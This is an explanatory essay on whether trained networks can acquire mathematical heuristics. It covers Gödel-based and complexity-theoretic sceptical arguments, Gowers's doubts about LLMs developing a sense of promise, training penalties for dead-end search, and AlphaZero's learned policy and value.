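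Most mathematicians trust the axioms of ordinary arithmetic and would accept the corresponding Gödel sentence. But a programmer can give a computer the extra axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and the computer can then prove that sentence. The enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence, and a person and a computer would both have to assume that the enlarged system is consistent to accept it. It isn't clear that the person has an advantage at any stage.

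If the argument worked, it would also apply to every algorithm, not just to networks, including the programs that Newell and Herbert Simon wrote by hand. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve. He classes this one as a claim about what computers can compute at all. He finds that many of the others depend on what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they seem to be about something else.

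Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a heuristic only has to suggest something worth trying, and it may be wrong. A network can guess that the Gödel sentence G is true, and it can be good at guessing without being consistent. So even if Penrose were right that some human insight is beyond any computer, a trained network could still have an excellent sense of which lemma to try next.

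### The argument from intractable learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose deny, but argue that nobody could feasibly *learn* that computation from data. They call this task intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million steps when *n* is 20 and about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100.

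Their argument has this structure:

1. To create human-like AI by learning from data, an engineer has to solve a problem they call AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. No fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists.
4. So nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data.

They define AI-by-Learning through an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs that consist of a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, and something a person might do in that situation. The pairs come from a probability distribution *D*. For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

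Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

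This standard is very low, yet van Rooij and colleagues derive an impossibility result from it. Their Ingenia Theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each item of data is a string of *n* bits with one further bit as its label. Either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of these is guaranteed to be true, and the task is to determine which. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable.

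Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could feed it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. We would test the program it produced on fresh data, repeat this several times and keep the best one. If it beat a coin toss by a noticeable margin, we would know that a perfect program exists. If not, we would conclude that none does, with only a small chance of error. We would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

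Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but which careful tests will show behaves differently from people in a vast number of situations. They apply the same conclusion to particular capacities, including problem-solving, reasoning and analogy. If they are right, we should not expect a trained network's heuristics to match ours.

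Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument uses *D* in two senses. In the first premise, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regularities of natural scenes. A method could succeed on human behaviour by exploiting this structure and still fail on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof does not hold.

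We could instead require Dr. Ingenia's method to work on every such distribution. Then the proof can work, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn to undo it. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is that hard to learn. Researchers have also proved that gradient descent fails on certain functions, but whether human judgement involves such functions is also an open question.

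Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with pictures. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, or even to separate dark images from bright ones. Networks learned to classify ImageNet years ago. The early successes used designs suited to natural images, and some other design may suit human behaviour.

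Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that they made everything easier for Dr. Ingenia than it is for real engineers, so the real task must be at least as hard. Giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data did make the task easier, but allowing any distribution made it harder, and they have not shown that the real task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

A more promising way to repair the proof relies on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Some of this behaviour may be impossible to learn. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner could predict the result from the messages alone. But another person could not predict it either, and the failure hardly shows a lack of intelligence. In more ordinary cases, the learner might also see the person's working, which could make the task much easier. Guerzhoy says that anyone who repairs the proof this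 way must show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in itself.

He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be too hard to learn. In his 2026 paper, he adds that arguments of this kind depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, P ≠ NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He also argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, then, unless P = NP, our existence would be an extraordinarily unlikely accident. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the mind is purely physical, but it does not quite answer van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because their theorem is about learning from samples of human behaviour, and evolution had no such samples.

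### Copying a mind and learning useful heuristics

In AI-by-Learning, a system succeeds by behaving like people. In positions where people usually miss the best move, a chess program that found it would do worse than one that made the same mistakes people make. An engineer who rewards a network whenever a proof checker accepts its proof is working on a different problem, because the network doesn't need to do what a mathematician would do as long as the proof is correct.

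If we extended the theorem to useful heuristics by letting *B*ₛ be the set of good moves in a position, the same reasoning would imply that learning to play Go well is intractable, which AlphaGo shows to be false in practice. The positions and good moves in Go are not an arbitrary distribution. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out more generally that results in complexity theory mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. As far as anyone knows, finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in general, but a delivery company can still find good routes with heuristics.

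The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are strong evidence that trained systems can acquire useful heuristics, since blind search could not have found those proofs. They are especially strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that trained systems "do not generalise" to cases that are absent or rare in the training data, because the proof of an open conjecture was not in that data to be copied.

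The same results are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can copy a human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept every proof and still call the systems decoys, because a machine may reach a correct proof by a route that no mathematician would take. The results don't refute Penrose's argument either, since any theorem that a proof checker accepts is by definition one that a formal system can prove. But if computers can prove such theorems, much of what mathematicians most want to do does not require the non-computable insight he describes.

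## Gowers's argument that a sense of promise may not emerge

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has a much narrower doubt than Penrose or van Rooij and colleagues. In his blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026), he accepts that large language models (LLMs) can prove difficult theorems, but asks whether training will also give them a "nose", his word for a sense of promise.

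He wrote the post a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems. One of them generalises a puzzle about parties. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but some groups of five don't. Suppose instead that two people can have any of *k* relationships. The problem is how large the party must be to guarantee three people who all have the same relationship to one another. OpenAI showed that this minimum size grows faster than exponentially in *k*. Gowers had once worked on the problem, and hadn't necessarily expected to see anyone solve it in his lifetime.

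He called the results "extraordinarily impressive", but reasoned that if LLMs were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would have produced many more such results because of their speed. This argument soon became much weaker. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Gowers. However, his reasons for thinking that a sense of promise may not emerge don't depend on the number of results.

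### How people find proofs with little search

Gowers had been interested for years in how people prune the search for a proof, and in 2022 he set up a research group to study it. Since Alan Turing, we have known that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, seemingly with very little backtracking. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers starts by asking what makes these proofs possible to find in a reasonable time and how people prune the search tree so severely.

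The group's approach was "good old-fashioned AI", which means understanding how people do a task well enough to program a computer to do it the same way. Gowers discouraged large searches even where a computer could manage them, because letting a program try silly options doesn't explain how people know that the options are silly. He hoped that within a few years such programs might be useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate.

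There was also a practical reason to avoid large searches. CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, a page about the project from a Cambridge mathematics institute, points out that a program can combine only a very small number of large searches before there are too many possibilities to check. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and a solver has to choose each from 1,000 candidates. If the solver has a perfect sense of promise, it recognises each right idea when it comes up, so the five searches add up to at most 5,000 tries. If it learns only at the end whether all five ideas work together, the possibilities multiply, and it may need 1,000⁵ tries, or a million billion.

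Four years later, Gowers wrote in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that his group had had to "swallow the bitter lesson". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. LLMs could now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, so one of the main motivations for its work had disappeared. Gowers still thinks it worthwhile to understand how people find proofs. But if a system can prove such theorems without anyone having worked out how people prune, we can infer little from its success about whether it prunes as they do.

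### Trying many ideas and digging deeper

Gowers begins with two clear strengths of LLMs: they can draw on a lot of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. He therefore guesses that they do best on problems where the right method is to try many ideas, most of them not very novel, until one succeeds. He guesses that people, for now, do better on problems where they have to dig deeper and deeper until they see the solution. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what digging deeper means.

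Gowers's evidence is how experts reacted to several of the solutions. They were amazed at first, but on closer inspection decided that the approach was not very new and that a suitable expert could have found it with the right small hint. This fits his guess but is weak evidence for it, because human proofs also often look easier once we have read them, and finding the right small hint may be most of the difficulty.

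He also wants to explain why the most famous results by LLMs had mostly been examples or counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that refutes a general claim, as a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. It would be tempting to say that LLMs are simply good at finding objects. However, mathematicians have to find things in almost every kind of proof. Someone who wants to show that every object with property P also has property Q may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. So Gowers suggests that what matters is *how* one looks, and he lists eight methods of finding an example:

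1. **Try standard examples.** Does every continuous curve have a definite slope at every point? The graph of |*x*|, which has a corner at zero, shows that the answer is no.
2. **Build one from standard parts**, for instance by taking products or limits of familiar objects.
3. **Leave the object open and work out what it needs.** To find 1,000 consecutive whole numbers that are not prime, consider *x* + 2, *x* + 3, …, *x* + 1,001 without choosing *x*. None of them is prime if *x* is a multiple of every number from 2 to 1,001, so we can multiply those numbers together to get *x*.
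4. **Try to prove that there is no such object.** Is *n*² + *n* + 41 always prime? Anyone who tries to prove it has to rule out 41 as a divisor, and will notice the trouble at *n* = 40, which gives 41 × 41.
5. **Make a guess, diagnose what is wrong with it, and improve it.**
6. **Build the object bit by bit, meeting one requirement at a time.** To find a decimal that is missing from an infinite list, make its first digit differ from that of the first number, its second digit from that of the second number, and so on.
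7. **Choose at random**, and show that a random choice has a good chance of working.
8. **Show that nearly every object works.** Fractions take up no length at all on the number line, so nearly every point on it is irrational.

Gowers expects LLMs to be very good at checking standard examples, building an object bit by bit, choosing one at random, and showing that nearly every object works. These are well-known techniques, though proving that a random choice works sometimes takes a new idea. He says leaving the object open, trying to prove the opposite, and improving a guess require more judgement about whether the approach is likely to be fruitful. He does not place building from standard parts in either group.

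In the example of the 1,000 consecutive numbers, a mathematician can quickly see that the requirements on *x* are easy to meet. In a research problem, a mathematician might add requirements for weeks before knowing whether any object could satisfy them all, and has to use judgement to decide long before then whether to continue.

Even so, Gowers thinks people would have an advantage only under "quite stringent" conditions. The search tree must be too large to search with moderate mathematical ability and brute force, yet someone with a good sense of which paths are promising must be able to reach the solution by pruning most of the tree.

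### Reductions that lead nowhere

Gowers's impression that LLMs did not yet have such a nose came from discussing open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model. It often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also often ended with the claim that it had not solved the problem but had reduced it to a narrower and more precise one. He writes that this "sounds very promising until it has happened five times" without obvious progress.

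A reduction can be correct and still useless. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To prove it, it is enough to show that for every whole number *n* greater than 1, there is some *k* (possibly zero) for which *n* − *k* and *n* + *k* are both prime, since they add up to 2*n*. This is the same conjecture in different words, though it may look like a more precise problem about pairs of primes placed symmetrically around a number. A proof checker would accept the reduction, so checking for correctness doesn't tell us whether we are any closer to a proof.

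Gowers is an excellent judge of mathematical progress, and says that OpenAI has given him early access to models but has never paid him. However, these were open problems, on which people also make many reductions that lead nowhere. To weigh his experience, we would need to know how often experts' reductions of the same problems are useful. His experience with the previous model had been more encouraging. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) quotes him as judging that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found, in under two hours, a result worthy of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

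### Published proofs hide the search

Gowers gives two reasons why a nose might not develop by itself as LLMs improve. One of them concerns what LLMs learn from:

1. To tell fruitful directions from fruitless ones, a learner needs examples of both.
2. LLMs learn mathematics mainly from finished proofs, which leave out the fruitless directions.
3. So it is not obvious how LLMs will learn to tell them apart.

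He had developed this idea the year before in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*. Mathematicians rarely mention their failed guesses, or how they worked out what was wrong with them. They also leave out thoughts such as "an Abelian group can't have this property, so I should look for a non-Abelian one". A published proof therefore often introduces an object without explaining where it came from, and then shows that it works. Gowers noticed that when an LLM could not prove something, it would often imitate this style and introduce an object that didn't work.

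His solution at the time was better data. His group planned to collect about 1,000 proofs in which every idea has a visible origin. Contributors would enter each proof through an interface that only let them select expressions already on the screen, click buttons and choose from short menus. They could not type in a formula, so they would have to generate each object by steps that someone might naturally take.

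The rules for these proofs let a contributor use a known theorem only if it is an obvious one to think of. Gowers's rule of thumb was that a theorem is obvious if it is among the first that ChatGPT suggests. When he asked how to show that a function takes the value 1 somewhere, ChatGPT's second suggestion was the intermediate-value theorem, which he had in mind. In Herbert Simon's terms, this is recognition, since features of the problem bring up the right piece of knowledge. So Gowers was willing to rely on an LLM for one kind of mathematical heuristic. A sense of promise is a different kind, because it involves judging an attempt that is already under way.

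In the same post, he predicted that without better data LLMs would reach a plateau and struggle with research-level problems. Within a year, LLMs were solving major open problems. This counts against the importance he gave to hidden search, though LLMs may have solved these problems another way and still lack a sense of promise.

The second premise is true of most mathematical writing. The Polymath projects, which Gowers started, are among the rare exceptions, because mathematicians worked on problems together in public and posted many ideas that failed.

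Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the argument, because the model trains on its own attempts, which include fruitful and fruitless directions that never appeared in any paper. If it tries a problem eight times and succeeds once, the update makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the seven failures slightly less likely.

Gowers says that people also learn little about research from other mathematicians' experience, and that much of what they learn comes from doing it. He presents this learning by doing as a difference between people and LLMs. That is fair for pretraining, but LLMs can also learn by doing through reinforcement learning, which greatly weakens his argument.

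A failed attempt may contain an excellent idea that the model gave up too soon, and training on a reward given at the end lowers the probability of that idea along with everything else in the attempt. A mathematician looking back at the attempt might notice that the idea was good and the calculation after it was wrong.

The other complication is that a model may never succeed on the problems where a sense of promise would help most. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none did better than average, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, a group of eight contains at least one success about 57 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, that falls to about 0.08 per cent. *POPE* (2026) describes this difficulty in a small language model trained on hard problems. Encouraging the model to vary its choices more left the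 share of problems with no correct solution in eight attempts close to what ordinary reinforcement learning gave. Mixing in easy problems did not solve the difficulty either, because the strategies the model learned on them did not guide its learning on the hard ones.

Students face a similar difficulty, since they would learn little about research from years of failing at famous conjectures. They practise on problems they can sometimes solve and hope that their judgement carries over to harder ones. We need experiments to find out whether a network's judgement carries over too, and the result from one small model doesn't settle the question for larger ones.

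### Cheap search and the incentive to prune

Gowers's other reason would apply even if LLMs had plenty of examples of dead ends. People search slowly, so they have to prune ruthlessly. A system that knows a great deal and works very fast has less need to. More formally:

1. Training strengthens an ability only if the ability increases the reward.
2. A fast system with broad knowledge can solve many problems by trying a lot of ideas.
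3. On those problems, better pruning hardly increases the reward.
4. So training may not produce ruthless pruning.

Gowers adds that the weakness might not be visible yet, because LLMs may so far have succeeded with methods that would be extremely inefficient for a person, on problems with few enough possibilities for those methods to work.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows when the third premise is true. If a system makes *N* independent attempts, and each succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

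1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *N* is 1,000, and that better pruning would double *p*:

| *p* before | Overall success before | Overall success after *p* doubles | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | almost 100% | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.10 |

Better pruning barely helps on the easiest problem, because a thousand attempts nearly always succeed without it. It makes a large difference on the harder problems. On the hardest problem, it doubles the chance of success, but that chance remains tiny, so the system would rarely receive a reward to learn from. The incentive to prune is therefore strongest on problems the system solves some of the time.

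This assumes that training rewards the thousand attempts as a group. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, each attempt earns its own reward, so the average reward per attempt is *p*. Doubling *p* from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the average reward, however many attempts the model makes later. Training therefore strongly rewards choosing better ideas, even on problems that a thousand attempts would easily solve. This makes Gowers's argument weak for systems whose brute-force search consists of many separate attempts.

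But a reasoning model also searches within a single attempt. It may write many thousands of words before answering, trying one approach, abandoning it and trying another, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used 50 tokens or 2,000.

So the same formula applies, with ideas in place of attempts. If an attempt has room for 100 ideas, and each has a 5 per cent chance of working, the attempt succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. Doubling the chance to 10 per cent adds only about half a percentage point. If there is room for only ten ideas, the same improvement raises the success rate from 40 to 65 per cent. The incentive to prune therefore depends on how long the model is allowed to think and how hard its training problems are. The ideas in one attempt are not independent,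 since a model can learn from its earlier failures, but the general point holds. Gowers's argument is most convincing when training problems are easy and the model has plenty of room to search.

### Training that penalises dead ends

As a remedy, Gowers suggests rewarding a system during training for solving a problem, but penalizing it if it explores too many dead ends or "cheats" by taking the answer from the literature. This might lead it to do research in a more human way, and so to solve kinds of problems on which LLMs have had little success.

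Researchers were already penalising long reasoning, partly because it is slow and expensive. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties as a primary way to make reasoning more efficient. The simplest version gives no reward to answers over a fixed length. *DLER* (2025) reports that this cut a model's response length by more than 70 per cent without reducing accuracy. Earlier attempts had lost accuracy, which *DLER* attributes to poor optimisation methods rather than the penalty itself.

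This result suggests that much of the model's reasoning had been unnecessary, as we would expect if reward for correct answers gives little incentive to keep reasoning short. But we can't conclude that the model had learned to recognise bad ideas sooner, because it might instead have repeated itself less or checked its answers fewer times. *NPG-Muse* (2025) warns that penalising length can also limit deeper reasoning.

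A similar problem affects a comparison in *Ring-Zero* (2026). Its model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, used 6,368 tokens on average for competition problems, less than half as many as each of four other models. *Ring-Zero* suggests the model had cut out redundant exploration. But the comparison covers only problems that all five models solved, so it is weak evidence about harder ones, where pruning matters most.

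One way to protect deeper reasoning is to adjust the penalty to the problem's difficulty. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty on a correct answer shrinks when the model rarely solves the problem. In the simplest case, a problem the model solves 10 per cent of the time would carry a tenth of the full penalty. This leaves room to explore hard problems, but also removes much of the pressure to explore them efficiently.

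Other researchers have penalised something closer to a dead end:

- *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan how to make a molecule from available ingredients. The model can call a tool that suggests single reaction steps. The first 20 calls are free, and each further call costs 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3.
- *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains a system to prove that security protocols are safe. Every step of a proof costs 1 point, a rule that it takes from AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system. There is an extra penalty for moving to a state with more options to consider.
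- *SAAS* (2026) trains a model that looks up information to answer questions. It penalises look-ups beyond the number a question needs, but only when the answer is completely correct, so that the model does not learn to avoid looking things up altogether.

AlphaProof's rule was a version of Gowers's remedy, in use before he proposed it. But a penalty per step mainly favours short proofs, and a solver can reach a short proof after exploring thousands of dead ends. *RetroAgent*'s penalty is closer to his suggestion because it counts what the model tried along the way. It is capped at 0.3, though, so a search with 35 calls receives the same penalty as one with 500.

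The experiment most relevant to a sense of promise is by Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*. They gave small language models a list of facts and rules and asked them to prove a conclusion. Suppose the facts are that Terah is Abraham's father, Abraham is the father of Isaac and Ishmael, and Isaac is Jacob's father, and the goal is to prove that Abraham is an ancestor of Jacob. Inferring that Terah is an ancestor of Ishmael would be correct, but it wouldn't help.

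Opedal and colleagues trained the models with help from A\*, a search method from 1968. For each statement that it could explore next, A\* calculates

priority = cost so far + estimated cost still to go

and it always explores the statement with the lowest total. The estimate does the same job as a sense of promise. If it is zero for every statement, A\* has no idea which ones lie closer to the goal and wastes a lot of effort. If the estimate is good enough, A\* explores as few statements as any method with the same information could.

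The models were first trained to imitate records of A\* searches. Some were then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded steps that A\* favoured. On one set of problems, a model with about 3 billion weights went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5 per cent, with an efficiency of 97.5 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that was only given examples in its prompt, reached 79.6 per cent correct proofs and 94.3 per cent efficiency. So gradient training can teach a network to search efficiently, at least on small logic problems.

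Gowers hoped that a penalty for waste would help a system solve more problems, but this experiment doesn't support that. Rewarding only correctness gave the highest accuracy, while the rewards based on A\* gave up some accuracy for efficiency. However, the experiment used problems that small models could learn to solve, and his hope concerns problems where inefficient search fails completely. Opedal and colleagues could also calculate the distance to the goal, because a program could solve all of their problems, whereas nobody can calculate how far a half-finished proof is from settling an open conjecture. An estimate of that distance may not have to be exact, though. On a set of problems with a larger search space, the models were more accurate after training with an imperfect estimate than with the true distance.

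It is also hard to decide which dead ends to penalize. Gowers describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The theorem says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. He seems to have begun by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He then found that for *n*th powers the process always ends in a constant, *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). This did not help him prove the theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he later studied them. A penalty that simply counted dead ends would have discouraged him from exploring them.

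Two of the methods that Gowers thinks need judgement, trying to prove the opposite and improving a guess, also work by learning from failure. A good penalty would have to distinguish failures the solver learned from, unlike a fifth reduction that taught it nothing. Making that distinction already requires some of the judgement the penalty is supposed to produce.

### The cap-set test

Gowers would be confident that LLMs had overcome this difficulty if one found a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. A simple case of the problem comes from the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection without a set has 20 of the 81 cards. The cap-set problem is to determine how this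 maximum grows with *n*, the number of features.

There are 3ⁿ cards, and for decades mathematicians could prove only that the maximum was slightly smaller than this. In 2016 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that the maximum grows no faster than about 2.756ⁿ, which is far smaller when *n* is large. Gowers says their method was completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a burst of work followed as people learned what it could do.

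This example also illustrates his point about hidden search. Gowers explained in his post on motivated proofs that the crucial use of polynomials came from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach. They say in their introduction that they use "the polynomial method", and the idea then simply appears in the statement of their first lemma. A reader would learn that the idea works, but not why anyone thought of it.

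Surprise is imperfect evidence of how a system found a proof. A very fast system could reach a surprising method by luck, so Gowers adds that the methods should be hard to find by accident and should seem natural with hindsight. A surprising proof might also rely on an argument somewhere in the training data, in which case someone else did the deep thinking. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature and checking whether the problems they solve have anything in common, though he thinks even this would be difficult.

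Gowers says explicitly in his post that he is not claiming LLMs will "never be able to do X", and he allows that they might have a sense of promise as good as ours within a year or two, perhaps just through further scaling. In 2017, the abstract of his talk *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* already said that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. Some readers nevertheless took the post as a claim that LLMs cannot think creatively. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises another outlet for portraying him as a sceptic.

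## Learning to judge which moves and ideas are promising

Board games are the easiest place to see gradient training produce a sense of which moves are promising, because a program can always play a game to the end and find out who wins, while a mathematician can't always finish a proof to test an idea. The standard example is AlphaZero, which extended DeepMind's earlier work on AlphaGo. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, with no human games.

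Until then, people had written the heuristics of the strongest chess programs. The champion program Stockfish scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and used other handwritten rules to choose which moves to examine first. This approach failed in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful heuristics for the game, so programs had to learn them, first from databases of games and later by playing against themselves.

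### AlphaZero's training loop

For any position *s*, AlphaZero's network produces two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The policy **p** gives a probability to each move. The value *v* estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. Training improves both outputs by repeating four steps:

1. The program searches from the current position, using the policy and value to decide where to look.
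2. It plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
3. When the game ends, it records the result, *z*.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that, for each position in the game, the policy moves towards the search's choices and the value moves towards *z*.

A search consists of many simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows one path down the tree until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network estimates that position's value, and the program updates its averages for the moves along the path. To choose each step of the path, it takes the move with the highest score:

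score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value of this move in earlier simulations, and *P* is the policy's probability for it. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and the constant *c* sets how much to explore. So the search favours moves that have done well or that the policy gives a high probability, but a move's exploration bonus shrinks each time the search visits it.

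After the search, the program calculates each move's share of the visits. These shares, written **π**, are the new training target for the policy. The full loss is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second sums over all moves *a* and is large when the policy gives a low probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term discourages large weights, where θ is the weights and λ is a small constant.

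This works because the search looks ahead, so it usually evaluates moves better than the policy alone. Near the end of a game, the search reaches actual wins and losses, so the network can learn to evaluate late positions fairly early in training. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those evaluations, and good estimates gradually spread back towards the opening.

### A search with three moves

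Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. For simplicity, suppose the network's estimate, from the point of view of the player choosing, is always −0.2 after A, 0.5 after B and 0 after C. Let *c* be 1, let *Q* be 0 for an unvisited move, and let *N* start at 1 because the network has already evaluated the position once.

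| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.17 | B |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.28 | A |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.30 | B |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.32 | B |

Simulations 4 to 7 also choose B. The search starts with A, the move to which the policy gives the highest probability, finds that it leads to a poor position, and uses most of the remaining simulations on B. After ten simulations, A has two visits, B has eight and C has none, so the new target is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C.

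Training pushes the policy towards this target. If one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 acted directly on the three numbers from which the network computes its probabilities, the policy would become 0.41 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.09 for C, so the search would start with B next time. The update also changes the value estimate. If the estimate was 0.1 and the player wins, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the update raises the estimate.

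The update slightly changes weights that the network uses for every position. If move B was good because it attacked a badly defended king, the network will probably become slightly more likely to attack badly defended kings in other positions. Over millions of games, these changes add up to general tendencies, which is why the network can judge positions that never came up in training.

The example also includes pruning. The policy gives C a low probability, so the search doesn't visit it until simulation 32. But C's bonus keeps growing with *N* while it waits, so a low probability delays a move without excluding it forever. In training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

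AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, and overtook Stockfish after four. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its judgement made up for searching far less. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most common human openings on its own.

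The policy and value are heuristics that the network learned, so AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that gradient training can't produce heuristics. Silver and colleagues call its selective search arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's, which is fair as a comparison of the two programs. But at 80,000 positions per second, AlphaZero searches nearly five million positions in a minute-long move, far more than any grandmaster could consider.

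### Chess without search

AlphaZero searched during its matches, so the results don't measure its judgement alone. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared versions with and without search in a tournament between chess programs. AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move, 1992 when it simply chose the move with the best value, and 1777 when it used only its policy. With a gap of 478 points, the best version without search should score only about 6 per cent against the version with it.

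AlphaZero's engineers had designed its network to work with search. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play using judgement alone, so they trained a larger one, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) with 270 million weights. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This gave them 15.3 billion examples. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates, and in play it chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

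The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. A chess player can develop intuition similarly, by analysing games slowly at home and then recognising the patterns at the board.

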